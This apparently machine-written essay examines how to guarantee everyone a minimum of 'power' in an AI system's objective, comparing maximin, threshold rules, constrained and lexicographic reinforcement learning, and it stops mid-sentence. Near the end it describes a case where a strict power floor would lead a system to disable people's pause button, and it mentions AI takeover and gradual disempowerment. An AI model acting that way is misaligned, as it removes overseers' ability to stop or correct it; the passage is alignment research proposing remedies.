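# Guaranteeing everyone enough power instead of maximizing the minimum

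## Human power, the maximin rule and the idea of enough

Human power, also called control, is a person's capability to bring about a wide range of goals they might have. Some AI safety researchers have proposed that AI systems should protect or increase this capability, because they fear that people will lose it as machines take over more decisions. This could happen suddenly, if AI systems seize power, or slowly, through many transfers of control that each look unremarkable. A system with this objective has to keep a wide range of goals within a person's reach, but it does not need to know which of them the person wants.

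A system that serves one person can simply aim to give that person more power. Most systems affect many people, though, and giving one person more control can leave another with less, so designers need a rule for comparing distributions of power. The maximin rule ranks distributions only by how much power the least powerful person has, however much everyone else loses when that person gains more. A threshold rule secures a set amount of power for each person, then leaves the system free to pursue other aims. Philosophers have debated both ideas for decades, mostly in relation to income or welfare. For an AI system, the open question is whether a threshold can keep maximin's protection against disempowerment while avoiding its extremism. Examining that question first requires a numerical measure of power.

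### Putting a number on power

An early proposal came from work on adaptive systems. Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*, observed that more sugar around a bacterium, a higher rank for a chimpanzee and more money for a person have something in common, namely that each brings more options. Counting the available actions would be a crude way to measure this, since two actions may have the same result and one action may have different results on different occasions. They turned instead to channel capacity, a notion from information theory for the largest amount of information that a sender can get through to a receiver over a noisy line. In their measure, which they call empowerment, the agent's actions are the transmitted signal and the agent's later perceptions are the received one:

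E = max I(A; S), taken over all ways of choosing A

Here A is a sequence of n actions and S is the state of the agent's sensors n steps later. I(A; S) is the mutual information between them, the average number of bits S carries about A. Because E is a maximum, it describes what the agent could do, regardless of what it does.

Suppose a panel has eight switches and each lights a different lamp. The person at the panel has log2 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. If an electrician rewires the switches in pairs, so that only four lamps respond, empowerment falls to 2 bits. If the lamps come on at random whatever the person presses, it is zero. Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026) note in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* that in deterministic settings, like the first two, empowerment is the logarithm of the number of courses of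 events that one can tell apart.

The formula leaves out what a person might want, which is a serious gap if the aim is to protect people. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that an assistant maximising empowerment can choose an interface with wide influence over irrelevant details over one through which the person could attain every goal they might hold. A lift with scrambled wiring illustrates a related failure. Its eight buttons reliably lead to eight different floors, but never to the floor on the label. The capacity is still 3 bits, because the choice of button fully determines where the lift stops, yet a passenger who trusts the labels never reaches the floor they want. A passenger who worked out the wiring would regain control, so any measure that detects the problem has to include some model of how people behave.

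Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, built such a measure. They represent a goal as a set of states of the world in which the goal counts as attained. For every possible goal g, the AI system estimates a capability C_g between 0 and 1, which is the probability that the person would attain g if they were pursuing it, discounted for delay. The calculation runs backwards from the end. C_g is 1 in any state where the goal already holds and 0 in a final state where it does not. In every other state it is the expected capability one step later, multiplied by a discount factor below 1. Individual power then combines the capabilities over all goals:

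I = log2 Σ C_g^ζ

The exponent ζ (zeta) is greater than 1 and determines how heavily unreliable attainment counts against a person. Take someone who can reliably attain any one of eight goals and has no chance at the rest. Each of the eight has C_g = 1, and 1 to any power is 1, so the sum is 8 and the person has log2 8 = 3 bits. Each additional bit means twice as many such goals.

If the same eight goals each succeed only half the time, each contributes a quarter when ζ = 2, the value that Heitzig and Potham favour. The sum is 2, so the person has 1 bit of power, the same as someone with two certain options. With ζ = 1, the sum would be 4 and the person would have 2 bits.

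The logarithm and the exponent both follow from conditions that Heitzig and Potham impose on any acceptable measure. One condition is that power should add up over independent parts of life. A person with eight options at work and four at home has 32 combinations, which gives log2 32 = 5 bits of power, the sum of 3 bits from work and 2 from home. Another condition is neutrality, under which only the capabilities count, not which goals they belong to. They also require that some possible goal holds in every state, so power never falls below 0 bits, the level at which a person has no choice left.

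The two measures differ when people make mistakes. Empowerment rises with every option added to a menu, but the goal-based measure eventually falls, because a fallible person picks the wrong item more often from a longer menu. Heitzig and Potham find that the best menu for a single person who errs at random has about (e^β − 1)/(ζ − 1) items, where β measures how accurately the person chooses. If the wanted item is nine times as likely to be picked as each of the others, then e^β = 9, and with ζ = 2 the best menu has eight items. The person picks the wanted item with probability 9/16, which gives 1.34 bits of power, against 3 bits of empowerment for the same menu.

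The number still leaves out parts of what people mean by power. In *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment*, Bales distinguishes domination, where AI systems hold illegitimate power over people, from incapacitation, where people lose the capacity to build flourishing lives, and disenfranchisement, where humanity no longer influences the decisions that shape civilisation. A count of attainable goals comes closest to measuring incapacitation. It can miss domination, because a person's score stays high if a stronger party could overrule them but the system predicts that this party will leave them alone. Disenfranchisement is a loss to humanity as a whole, which a list of individual scores may not reflect, although Heitzig and Potham mention that one could also score groups by the goals they can reach together. The score also depends on how finely the possible goals are divided, since a finer list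 yields more bits for the same life. These are reasons for caution about small differences in measured power, which maximin acts on.

### Maximin and leximin

Write a distribution of power over n people as x = (x1, ..., xn), with each entry in bits. Maximin ranks x above y if and only if

min(x1, ..., xn) > min(y1, ..., yn).

A system that follows the maximin rule compares the lowest level of power in each distribution it could bring about and chooses the distribution where that level is highest.

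Maximin ranks two distributions as tied whenever their lowest figures are equal. It therefore treats (3, 6, 8, 9) and (3, 3, 8, 9) as tied, though the second person has 64 attainable goals in the first distribution and 8 in the other, and nobody gains from that person's loss. Leximin breaks this tie. It first sorts each distribution from lowest to highest, so that x(1) is the smallest entry and x(n) the largest. It then ranks x above y if and only if there is a position k at which x(k) > y(k), while x(j) = y(j) at every earlier position j. In other words, it compares the worst-off person in each distribution, then the second worst-off if those are tied, and so on up the order. Leximin therefore ranks (3, 6, 8, 9) higher, and it agrees with maximin whenever the lowest figures differ.

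Both rules are most appealing when compared with adding up everyone's bits. A sum ranks (0, 8, 9, 10), which totals 27, above (3, 6, 8, 9), which totals 26. One person loses every choice they had so that three others, who already had plenty, can have more. Maximin rules out this trade. As long as (3, 6, 8, 9) remains available, the system will not bring about an outcome in which anyone has less than 3 bits, however many people would benefit. This is a strong guarantee against AI systems disempowering a minority for the convenience of the majority.

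The guarantee, however, applies to the lowest position rather than to a particular person. If the first and fourth people in (3, 6, 8, 9) change places, the old and new distributions tie under both rules, although the fourth person has fallen from 9 bits to 3. Each person is assured of not ending up below the minimum the system could secure for everyone.

Maximin also has the practical advantage of giving the same ranking whether power is measured in bits or in numbers of goals, because it only compares who has more and who has less. A rule that adds up power requires choosing between these measures, since the relative size of people's gains depends on which one is used. If one person goes from 8 goals to 16 and another goes from 256 to 512, each gains one bit, but the second gains 32 times as many goals.

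### What the last tenth of a bit costs

The maximin rule is extreme because it gives no weight to how much power anyone above the bottom has. Suppose an AI system can bring about either of two distributions of power among four people.

| Person | A: bits | A: goals | B: bits | B: goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 3 | 8 | 3.1 | 8.6 |
| Second | 6 | 64 | 3.1 | 8.6 |
| Third | 8 | 256 | 3.1 | 8.6 |
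| Fourth | 9 | 512 | 3.1 | 8.6 |
| Total | 26 | 840 | 12.4 | 34.3 |

Maximin picks B, because 3.1 is more than 3. Leximin also picks B, since the first comparison decides between them. The first person gains 0.1 bit and the other three together lose 13.7, so the total falls by 13.6 bits. The fourth person's attainable goals fall from 512 to between eight and nine.

A tenth of a bit is very little. With ζ = 2, someone who attains each of eight goals with probability 0.966 has 2.9 bits of power, and someone who attains them with certainty has 3. That difference could easily be smaller than the error in the system's model of the person. Heitzig and Potham expect such errors and expect their metrics to miss subtle aspects of power, so they advise against fully maximising even their own, smoother way of combining people's power.

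The maximin rule also sets no limit on how much others can lose for each bit the worst-off person gains. Replace the 3.1 in B with 3 + ε, where ε is any positive number below 3. Maximin still ranks B above A, although the first person gains only ε and the others lose a total of 14 − 3ε. The loss per bit gained is 14/ε − 3, which grows without bound as ε shrinks. Adding more people who have 9 bits in A and 3 + ε in B increases the loss further without changing the ranking.

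Political philosophers met this problem in the work of John Rawls, whose difference principle is the best-known relative of maximin. *Two Interpretations of the Difference Principle* describes how this principle fits into his theory. One principle of the theory secures personal and political liberties for everyone. Another allows social and economic inequalities only if they go with positions open to all under fair equality of opportunity and improve, ideally maximise, the life situation of the least advantaged group. Rawls argued that people would agree to these terms behind a veil of ignorance, where nobody knows what their place in society will be, so each has reason to make the worst place as good as possible.

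Harsanyi (1975), in *Can the Maximin Principle Serve as a Basis for Morality?*, attacked that step of the argument. He argued that maximin leads to absurd results as a rule for decisions under uncertainty. In his well-known example, a person must turn down an excellent job in Chicago and stay in a poor one in New York because the flight might crash. He thought reasonable people behind the veil would maximise expected utility, which leads to a form of utilitarianism. He also objected to the distribution itself, writing that Rawls's theory would force society to discriminate against the legitimate needs of anyone with good fortune of any kind, whether money, reasonably good health or talent. The second, third and fourth people in the invented case are in that position, because maximin gives no weight to their 6, 8 and 9 bits whenever the first person can have slightly more.

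In the preface to the revised edition of *A Theory of Justice* (1999), Rawls still defended the book's central doctrines. He had also considered the objection that tiny changes at the bottom could decide what happens to everyone else, and replied that he did not intend the principle for such abstract possibilities. The reply has some force for his own subject, the basic institutions of a society, where liberties and opportunities are already secure and policies that help the poorest slightly while ruining everyone else are hard to find. It is much weaker for an AI system that applies maximin to its individual actions. A capable planner searches through a very large number of possible outcomes, and the rule requires it to choose one that raises the lowest figure even slightly, whatever happens to everyone else.

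### Enough

In *Equality as a Moral Ideal* (1987), Harry Frankfurt proposed a different way to care about the people at the bottom. He argued that what matters morally is "not that everyone should have the same, but that each should have enough". If everyone had enough, it would not matter morally whether some had more than others. The views that grew from this proposal are called sufficientarianism. Frankfurt mainly wanted to criticise egalitarians, and Benbaji, in *The Doctrine of Sufficiency*, remarks that his positive case is incomplete because he never developed the idea into a definite ethics of distribution. In particular, anyone turning the idea into a rule for a machine still has to say how to treat people who do not yet have enough.

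Paula Casal, in *Why Sufficiency Is Not Enough* (2007), made the proposal easier to assess by separating two claims in it. The positive thesis is that it is especially important for people to live above a certain threshold. The negative thesis is that certain further distributive requirements do not matter. *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* quotes her description of the negative thesis as a "rejection of egalitarian and prioritarian reasoning at least above some critical threshold". Egalitarians object to the gap between people. Prioritarians give more weight to a benefit the worse off its recipient is, whether or not anyone else has more. According to the negative thesis, neither consideration applies among people who have enough.

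One can accept the positive thesis and reject the negative one, which is roughly what Casal did. According to *How Sufficient is Sufficiency?* (2007), a note on a reading group's discussion of her article, she concluded that principles of sufficiency can supplement principles of equality and priority but cannot replace them. An engineer designing an AI system can likewise guarantee everyone a minimum of control, which needs only the positive thesis, and still make the system favor more equal distributions above that minimum. The negative thesis also allows a ceiling on how much anyone may have, since, as *Sufficiency, Limits, and Multi-Threshold Views* points out, Casal's wording does not reject upper limits.

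Applying this idea to power requires a threshold, τ (tau). A person with at least τ bits of power has enough. Under the simplest threshold rule, the system looks for distributions in which xi ≥ τ for every person i, then chooses among them by a secondary aim, such as total power, total welfare or its user's instructions.

If τ is 3 bits, the first of the four people has exactly enough power in distribution A, and the others have more. In B everyone has 3.1 bits. Both distributions meet the guarantee, so the rule gives the system no reason to give up 13.6 bits to raise the first person by 0.1. The system is free to pick A, and will do so if its secondary aim is to maximise total power. If its secondary aim were equality, it would still choose B. The rule also still prevents the system from trading one person away for the benefit of others. The distribution (0, 8, 9, 10) has a larger sum of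 bits than A, but the rule excludes it as long as A or B is available, however many people would gain, because one person falls below τ.

The result depends on where the threshold is set. If τ is 3.05 bits, B meets the guarantee but A no longer does, so the threshold rule requires the same sacrifice as maximin. The threshold rule removes the requirement to keep raising the lowest person once they have enough, but until then others may have to give up just as much for each gain. When 3 bits is enough, the rule also leaves the first person at 3 bits in A unless the secondary aim favours raising them, whereas maximin would always raise them to 5 if the system could do so with almost no loss to others.

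How much this matters depends on two tests for any rule that distributes human power. The first, which adding up bits fails, is whether the rule protects each person, so that no benefit to others, however large or widely spread, can make up for the loss of that person's basic control. The second, which maximin fails, is whether the rule avoids unlimited sacrifice, so that a tiny gain for the least powerful person cannot justify unlimited losses for everyone else.

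## Writing a guaranteed minimum into an AI system's objective

Engineers have at least four ways to write a formula for an instruction such as "make sure everyone has at least 3 bits of power, then do what the user asks." They can forbid every plan that leaves somebody below the threshold, rank the guarantee ahead of all other aims, penalize the system for each shortfall, or keep a single measure of everyone's power from falling too far. These formulas differ in what the system does when it cannot meet the guarantee, and in whether large benefits to other people can override it.

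### A hard constraint

Reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards, usually describes the system's situation as a Markov decision process. This consists of a set of states, the actions available in each, the probability that an action leads from one state to another, and a reward for each step. A policy π is a complete rule for choosing actions. A constrained Markov decision process adds costs, such as damage or entry into unsafe states. *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs* (2025) defines the safe policies as those whose expected costs stay within set limits, and the system looks for the one with the highest reward. A floor on power gives each person a constraint of their own:

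maximise V(π) subject to I_i(π) ≥ τ for every person i

Here V(π) measures how well the policy serves the secondary aim, and I_i(π) is the power of person i under that policy.

Engineers rarely search through the safe policies directly. They usually give each constraint a Lagrange multiplier, a number λ_i that cannot be negative, and solve

max over π, min over λ, of V(π) + Σ λ_i (I_i(π) − τ)

If a policy leaves person i below τ, the bracket is negative, and increasing λ_i can make the whole expression arbitrarily low, so that policy cannot be optimal. During training, the algorithm raises a person's multiplier while they are below τ and lowers it while they are above. *On Bellman's principle with inequality constraints* (Chong, Miller and Adaska, 2011) mentions the usual interpretation of multipliers as prices.

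Suppose the secondary aim is total power, and the system can bring about either (0, 8, 9, 10), with 27 bits in total, or distribution A, (3, 6, 8, 9), with 26. While the multipliers are zero, it picks the first because the total is higher. The first person is then 3 bits short of the minimum, which raises λ_1. The score of (0, 8, 9, 10) becomes 27 − 3λ_1 while A stays at 26, so the system switches to A once λ_1 exceeds one third. If the other three people stood to gain a hundred times as much, λ_1 would rise until the penalty outweighed that gain too. As long as the system can meet the hard constraint, the constraint therefore protects each person's minimum, however much others would gain from violating it.

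Human power is awkward to constrain, however. In a standard constrained process, the constrained quantity at each step depends only on the current state and action. In Heitzig and Potham's measure, what a person can attain also depends on what the system will do later, so a person's power in a given state changes whenever training changes the policy. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Using Successor Representations* (2026) notes that multiplier methods converge to the optimal policy with unlimited data because standard problems have a zero duality gap, meaning that solving for the multipliers gives the same best value as solving the original constrained problem. Extending this result to human power would require a new proof.

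Guaranteeing a floor in every state is also difficult because it needs a separate multiplier for each person in each state, which can mean infinitely many multipliers. According to *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning* (2026), sharing one multiplier across states tends to produce policies that are too cautious in safe regions and still unsafe in hazardous ones.

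The constraint also does not help the system choose when no option satisfies it. Suppose the only possible distributions are C = (0, 3, 3, 8), D = (2, 2, 2, 3) and E = (1, 2.5, 3, 9), again invented for illustration. Each leaves someone below 3 bits, so the constraint rules out all three without ranking them. In training, the multipliers would never stop rising.

### Ranking the guarantee first

A lexicographic objective always gives the system something to do. It ranks aims in order of importance, as a dictionary ranks words by their first letter before looking at the second. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) argues that instructions encoding moral principles should have this kind of priority over a user's instructions. A robot would then not take the car to fetch a coffee if doing so broke the rule against killing. Applied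 to power, the objective has two steps:

1. maximise M(π) = min over i of min(I_i(π), τ)
2. among the policies that achieve the highest M, maximise V(π)

The inner minimum caps each person's power at the threshold, so with a threshold of 3 bits, someone with 9 bits counts as having 3. *Thresholded Lexicographic Ordered Multiobjective Reinforcement Learning* (Tercan and Prabhu, 2024) studies objectives capped this way. *Urban Driving with Multi-Objective Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2018) applies the same cap to driving, with a minimum admissible value for each objective.

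Step 1 of the lexicographic objective works like maximin until everyone has at least τ. Clipping everyone's power at τ and then taking the lowest figure gives the same result as taking the lowest figure and then clipping it, so M = min(τ, min I_i). If two distributions both leave somebody below τ, M is the lowest person's power in each, and step 1 ranks the distributions exactly as maximin does. If everyone has at least τ in both, M equals τ in both and the secondary aim decides. Step 1 therefore treats A and B as tied, which leaves the system free to choose A. When only C, D and E are possible, the system picks D, whose lowest figure is 2.

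Below the threshold, the objective is still as extreme as maximin. It ranks (2.91, 2.91, 2.91, 2.91) above (2.9, 6, 8, 9), which gives up more than 14 bits in total to raise the minimum by 0.01 bits. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (2025) notes that, in general, lexicographic objectives put an infinitesimal increase in the first objective ahead of a large increase in the second.

A less obvious flaw appears when the system cannot raise one person to the guaranteed minimum. Suppose nothing can raise the first of four people above 1 bit. Then (1, 3, 3, 8) and (1, 1, 1, 20) tie at step 1. If the secondary aim is total power, the system picks the second distribution, because its total is 23 rather than 15. The second and third people lose the guarantee because the first person could not have it. Designers can fix this by applying leximin to the clipped figures. When the lowest figures tie, leximin compares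 the next lowest, so it picks the first distribution because 3 is more than 1.

A tolerance can be used instead of a fixed threshold. In *Lexicographic Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2022), the system keeps every policy that scores within ε of the best on the first objective, then uses the next objective to choose among them. If the first objective is the lowest person's power and ε is 0.2 bits, the system may choose A over B, because A's 3 bits are within 0.2 of B's 3.1. Tercan and Prabhu compare a tolerance to asking for a journey at most 20% slower than the fastest possible, and a threshold to asking for one that takes 30 minutes. A tolerance does not define how much control is enough. If the system could raise everyone to 10 bits, it would still have to secure at least 9.8 for each person, however much that hurt the secondary aim. Losses can also accumulate if the system applies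 the tolerance afresh at every decision, because each time it may give up another 0.2 bits of what it could still secure.

When the system can meet the floor for everyone, the lexicographic objective and the hard constraint select the same policies. Tercan and Prabhu make the general point that the order of importance no longer matters once every threshold can be met. For cases where the thresholds cannot all be met, they describe one method that adds constraints in order of importance until the problem becomes infeasible. Using this method for a floor on power would mean deciding whose guarantee comes first, which conflicts with treating people alike.

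The lexicographic form is also hard to learn. Many learning algorithms depend on the Bellman equation, which calculates an action's value from the value of the best actions at the next step, and Tercan and Prabhu explain that it does not hold for thresholded rankings. In their small maze example, the first objective is to reach a goal square and the second is to avoid bad squares. If the algorithm discounts later rewards, only the final move into the goal can reach the threshold, so everywhere else the system ignores the bad squares. Without discounting, every action reaches the threshold because the goal remains within reach, so the system doesn't have to go there. Similarly, a system meant to guarantee human power could indefinitely put off the help that would bring someone up to 3 bits, because at every step it could still provide that help later.

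Tercan and Prabhu's own method adjusts the policy directly. When improving one objective, it avoids changes that would harm more important objectives that are already met. In one maze test, 7 of 10 training runs produced policies that succeeded 90% of the time, and in another, 4 of 10 did. This is progress on a hard problem, but the method is far less reliable than people would expect a guarantee to be.

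### Putting a price on shortfalls

The simplest option is to subtract a fixed penalty for every bit by which anyone falls short:

maximise V(π) − λ Σ max(0, τ − I_i(π))

This resembles the multiplier method, except that the designer sets λ in advance and training does not change it. With λ fixed, a large enough gain to other people can outweigh the penalty. Suppose V is total power and λ is 10. Taking one person from 3 bits to 0 then lowers the objective by 33 points, 30 from the penalty and 3 from the lost power itself, and the system will do it if 34 other people, all above the threshold, gain one bit each. Raising λ to 1,000 raises the number needed to 3,004, which is not many for a system with millions of users. A finite penalty therefore fails the first test from the previous section, that no benefit to others may outweigh the loss of a person's basic control. *Position* (2025) favours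 constraints over fixed penalties in deep learning generally.

A penalty offers more protection if the secondary aim has a limited range. If V never varies by more than R, the system will never choose a total shortfall larger than R/λ when it could have met the floor. With R = 100 and λ = 1,000, it would never accept more than a tenth of a bit of shortfall in total, though it might still accept less. *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents* (Nayebi, 2025) uses large gaps between weights in a related way, to place four safety objectives above a bounded task reward. Total power and total welfare do not have a limited range, because they grow with the number of people affected.

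The penalty always ranks the options. C and D each have a combined shortfall of 3 bits. E has a combined shortfall of 2.5 bits and the highest total power, so with total power as the secondary aim, the system picks E whatever the value of λ. Under the lexicographic objective, it picks D from the same three options.

### A limit on aggregate power

The three forms so far need a separate figure for each person and a value for τ. Heitzig and Potham suggest constraints that need neither. They combine everyone's individual power into a present aggregate

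P = −log2 Σ 2^(−ξI_i)

where the inequality-aversion parameter ξ sets how strongly low power outweighs high power. A long-term aggregate, L, then combines P over the possible futures. Their main proposal is that an AI system should aim for high L, but they mention that it could pursue another goal under the condition that L must not decrease over time, or must not fall below its value at the start. They warn that such a condition may be infeasible. If a drought shrinks everyone's options whatever the system does, for example, no available action will keep L from falling.

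An appendix to their paper develops the idea for a system that assists a particular user, perhaps by learning from the user's behaviour what they want. An action is permissible in state s if

E[2^(−L(s'))] ≤ 2^(−ηP(s)) / (1 − γ)

where s' is the state that follows, η sets how strongly periods of low power count against a future, and γ is the system's discount factor, a number below 1. When the parameter for aversion to uncertainty is 1, the left side is the expected discounted sum of 2^(−ηP) over the future. This quantity grows as people lose power, so one can read it as total expected disempowerment. The right side is what that sum would be if P stayed at today's level for ever, since 1 + γ + γ² + ... equals 1/(1 − γ). The user can have whatever they ask for, provided the system does not expect humanity as a whole to end up with less power than it has now.

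This condition protects only the aggregate, so an individual can still lose power. If distribution A is the present state and ξ and η both equal 1, the sum of 2^(−I_i) is 0.146. An action that permanently moved the distribution to (2.9, 9, 9, 9) would lower the sum to 0.140, so it would be permissible even though the first person would drop below 3 bits. The condition also measures change from today's level, so it does nothing for people who already have too little.

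Designers could instead choose the limit on P to correspond to a threshold for individuals. The following bounds are not in Heitzig and Potham's paper, but come directly from their formula. Since 2^(−P) is the sum of the positive terms 2^(−ξI_i), no single term can be larger than 2^(−P). If P is at least ξτ, then every 2^(−ξI_i) is at most 2^(−ξτ), so everyone has at least τ bits.

That limit can require up to log2 n bits more aggregate power than the floor does. When all n people have power of exactly τ, the sum is n × 2^(−ξτ), so P is only ξτ − log2 n. Lowering the limit to ξτ − log2 n removes the excess but weakens the guarantee. If everyone else's power is very high, their terms are close to zero and one person's term can make up nearly the whole sum, so that person's power can be up to (log2 n)/ξ bits below the threshold.

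With four people, τ = 3 and ξ = 1, the strict limit is P ≥ 3 and the lenient one is P ≥ 1.

| Distribution | Everyone has 3 bits? | P | P ≥ 3 | P ≥ 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: (3, 6, 8, 9) | yes | 2.77 | rejects | admits |
| B: (3.1, 3.1, 3.1, 3.1) | yes | 1.10 | rejects | admits |
| (5, 5, 5, 5) | yes | 3.00 | admits | admits |
| (1.2, 9, 9, 9) | no | 1.18 | rejects | admits |

The strict limit rejects A, in which everyone has enough power. If all four people have equal power, the strict limit requires each to have 5 bits. The lenient limit allows a distribution in which one person has 1.2 bits.

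The gap is very large for large populations. With 8 billion people, log2 n is about 33. If ξ is 1, the strict limit would require 36 bits each in an equal world, or nearly 70 billion attainable goals. The lenient limit would allow almost a billion people to have no power, as long as everyone else had enough to make their own terms negligible. A larger ξ narrows the gap, and at ξ = 33 no one could fall more than about 1 bit below the threshold. A designer who wants to protect individuals would do better to constrain each person's power directly and use an aggregate to compare outcomes that meet the floor.

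### When the guarantee has to hold

A guaranteed minimum also needs to specify when it applies. "Everyone has at least 3 bits" could mean at every moment, on average, or over each person's life, and this choice can matter as much as the formula.

The standard constrained process bounds the expected total cost as seen from the start. *Subprocess-Constrained Markov Decision Processes* (Gan and Mandal, 2026) points out that this lets low early costs offset high later ones and lucky paths offset unlucky ones. If the floor applies to a person's expected power, a system could give them 3.5 bits with probability 0.9 and nothing otherwise, because the average is 3.15 bits. Optimal policies under such constraints often randomize deliberately. In a two-state example in *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs* (2023), the best policy is random for almost every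 starting distribution.

Averages also make a person's treatment depend on events that did not happen. Chong and colleagues discuss an example by Haviv in which the expected frequency of visits to bad states must not exceed 0.125. Half the time, chance takes the system to a place where a fifth of its visits are to bad states. The other half, it must choose between an action that earns $10 a step and one that earns $20 a step but makes a tenth of its visits bad. The $20 action would meet the limit on its own, but the average over both branches would be 0.5 × (0.2 + 0.1) = 0.15, so the system must take the $10, even though it knows by then that the other branch can no longer occur. Chong and colleagues show that the limit in this branch is effectively 0.05. In other cases the effective limit can be looser than the original, and the adjustment grows as the branch the system is in becomes less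 likely. Under a floor on average power, someone in an improbable situation could therefore lose nearly all protection because things would probably have gone well.

Designers can rule out these trades by counting only violations, so that a surplus at one time can't offset a shortfall at another. *Instance-Dependent Regret for CMDPs with Step-Wise Constraints* (2026) counts violations at each step, and one of the measures in *Beyond Slater's Condition in Online CMDPs with Stochastic and Adversarial Constraints* (2025) counts them for each training episode. For power, the step-by-step version requires I_i ≥ τ in every state the system might reach.

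Gan and Mandal take a position in between, requiring that after every possible history, the expected discounted cost from that point on stays within a limit set by the current state. Past surpluses no longer count, though a later good period can still offset a bad one. They prove that finding even an approximately optimal policy of this kind is NP-hard (in practice, intractable for large problems) if the policy may consider only the present state. If it may also consider the past, their algorithm finds a nearly optimal policy in a reasonable time, and that policy exceeds the limits by no more than a margin the designer chooses.

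A guarantee over a whole life is more permissive still. Heitzig and Potham mention an alternative that first combines each person's power over time into a lifetime figure, with a discount factor that could reflect life expectancy. A designer could require this figure to be at least the figure for a constant 3 bits. With η = 1, a discount factor of 0.99 per step and no uncertainty, the requirement would allow at most 13 initial steps at 0 bits, even if the person had unlimited power afterwards. A plain average of bits would allow half a life at 0 bits and half at 6. But discounting weakens the guarantee over time, so after about 207 steps of nearly unlimited power, the system could leave the person at 0 bits permanently.

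A floor that applies at every moment may be too strict because it rules out temporary drops. Heitzig and Potham's capabilities include goals a person can reach later, so a patient under anaesthetic who can pursue their goals afterwards loses only a little power. Suppose a person can attain eight goals with certainty, and a hospital stay delays them all by four days. With a discount factor of 0.99 per day and ζ = 2, their power falls from 3 bits to 2.88. A strict floor at 3 would forbid the system from arranging the stay, even if it saved the person's life. Some margin for short interruptions seems unavoidable. The permissibility condition allows a generous margin for the aggregate. With γ = 0.9 and η = 1, P may drop by one bit for one step if it then stays 0.17 bits above its old level forever. Since the condition compares the future with the present state, after the drop it requires only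 that the lower level be maintained. It enforces the recovery only if the system correctly predicted its own later choices when it approved the drop.

Irreversible choices cause a deeper problem, because using one option can eliminate the others. Someone with exactly eight options, each of which permanently rules out the rest, has 3 bits of power only if the system will carry out whichever one they pick. Once it does, they no longer have 3 bits unless new options have opened up. A 3-bit floor at every moment would therefore require the system to be ready to obey but never do so. Heitzig and Potham's system, which has no floor, handles a similar case by asking for confirmation. This lets the person keep their options for longer, but the system eventually obeys, because otherwise the person would never have had those options. In the paper's worked example, with a 10% chance of human error at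 each step, the system asks once.

Voluntary delegation raises the same issue on a larger scale. A person might want to give an AI system permanent control over their savings, or over every decision about their work. A strict floor would make the system refuse if this left them below τ, which is paternalistic. A lifetime average might allow it, but would then equally allow someone to take the same control by force. One compromise is to let people delegate as much as they like, provided they can reverse it. If they can cancel with 30 days' notice, the worst case is a 30-day delay to all their goals, which reduces their power by 0.87 bits at the rates used above. Someone with 4 bits could accept these terms and stay above a floor of 3. By contrast, Heitzig and Potham show that when a system serving one fully rational person commits to its own future behaviour, it generally increases that person's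 power, because the person can then plan around the commitment.

If designers do want to allow permanent delegation by consent, the system has to keep a record of how people came to have little power. If it records only that two people have 1 bit each, it cannot distinguish the one who chose this from the one who did not. Gan and Mandal illustrate a similar problem with two starting states that have different limits but lead to the same later state, where one action brings both a reward and a cost. A policy based only on the later state must give up the reward in both cases, while a policy with memory can take it where the starting limit allows.

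The most serious test of a guaranteed minimum is whether people can still switch the system off. In a simple one-person model, Heitzig and Potham find that their system will usually let the person pause it but not destroy it, because destruction would end its help permanently. A strict floor could remove the pause button as well. In their model, access to that button gives the person 1 extra bit of power. If the person would have only 1 bit without the system's help, pausing leaves them with 2, so a system required to keep them at 3 bits in every state it might reach would have to disable the button. The risk is greatest where people have come to depend on the system. Heitzig and Potham suggest discouraging such dependence by having the system assume a certain failure rate for itself. Another remedy draws on Nayebi's ranking, which places deference to humans and access to the off switch above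 the task. If designers also ranked these two above the floor, the guarantee would no longer give the system a reason to stop people from turning it off.

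## Deciding how much control is enough

The examples so far have used a threshold of 3 bits, or eight attainable goals, without showing why that should be enough for anyone. The choice has large consequences. In the first example, raising τ from 3 bits to 3.05 made the system take 13.7 bits from three people to give 0.1 to another. Hassoun (2021) notes that there are few well-developed accounts of where a sufficiency threshold should lie, and believes that the existing ones give policymakers too little guidance. Most of these accounts concern money, welfare or capabilities, so a designer has to work out what each would imply for a measure of power.

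### Contentment

Frankfurt's definition, cited by Timmer (2021) in *Justice, Thresholds, and the Three Claims of Sufficientarianism*, is that people have enough money if they are content with having no more than they have, or if it would be reasonable for them to be content. This threshold involves no comparison between people, and Chung (2016) says in *Is Harry Frankfurt's "Doctrine of Sufficiency" Sufficient?* that it may differ from person to person.

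Applied to power, this gives each person their own threshold. Someone who wants to keep a garden and see friends might be content with 3 bits, while someone who wants to run for public office might need 8. This is appealing because the system does not have to push options on people who have no use for them.

The main objection to using contentment as the measure of enough is that people get used to what they have. Someone who has gradually handed most decisions to an AI system may be content with 1 bit. A system could even meet its guarantee by lowering people's expectations, which would make their slow loss of control look like success. One reply is that Frankfurt requires the contentment to be reasonable, and contentment that comes from habit or manipulation may not be. But then the level depends on what counts as reasonable, which the designer still has to decide.

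The level required for contentment may also rise with inequality. Robert Huseby, who defends a later version of the contentment threshold, says it is probably harder to be content when many other people are much better off (quoted in Knight, *Enough Is Too Much*). The system would also need to know what each person thinks of their own life, which would bring back a difficulty that Heitzig and Potham tried to avoid. They designed their measure to work without knowledge of anyone's actual goals, partly because those goals change and are hard to identify from behaviour.

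### Separate minimums for basic capabilities

The philosopher Martha Nussbaum lists ten things that every person needs: life; bodily health; bodily integrity; senses, imagination and thought; emotions; practical reason; affiliation; relations with other species; play; and control over one's environment. She holds that everyone has a claim to a minimum of each. London and Heidari (2023), in *Beneficent Intelligence*, built this idea into a formal model of how AI systems affect people.

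Their model describes a way of living as a vector b, which lists what a person does and is. Which vectors are open to someone depends on their resources, their personal characteristics and the society around them. A two-storey house, for instance, gives safe shelter to a person with strong legs but may not to someone who has grown frail. A function r scores each way of living on the basic capabilities, and a threshold vector θ_i contains the minimum for each one. The person's real freedom is then the set

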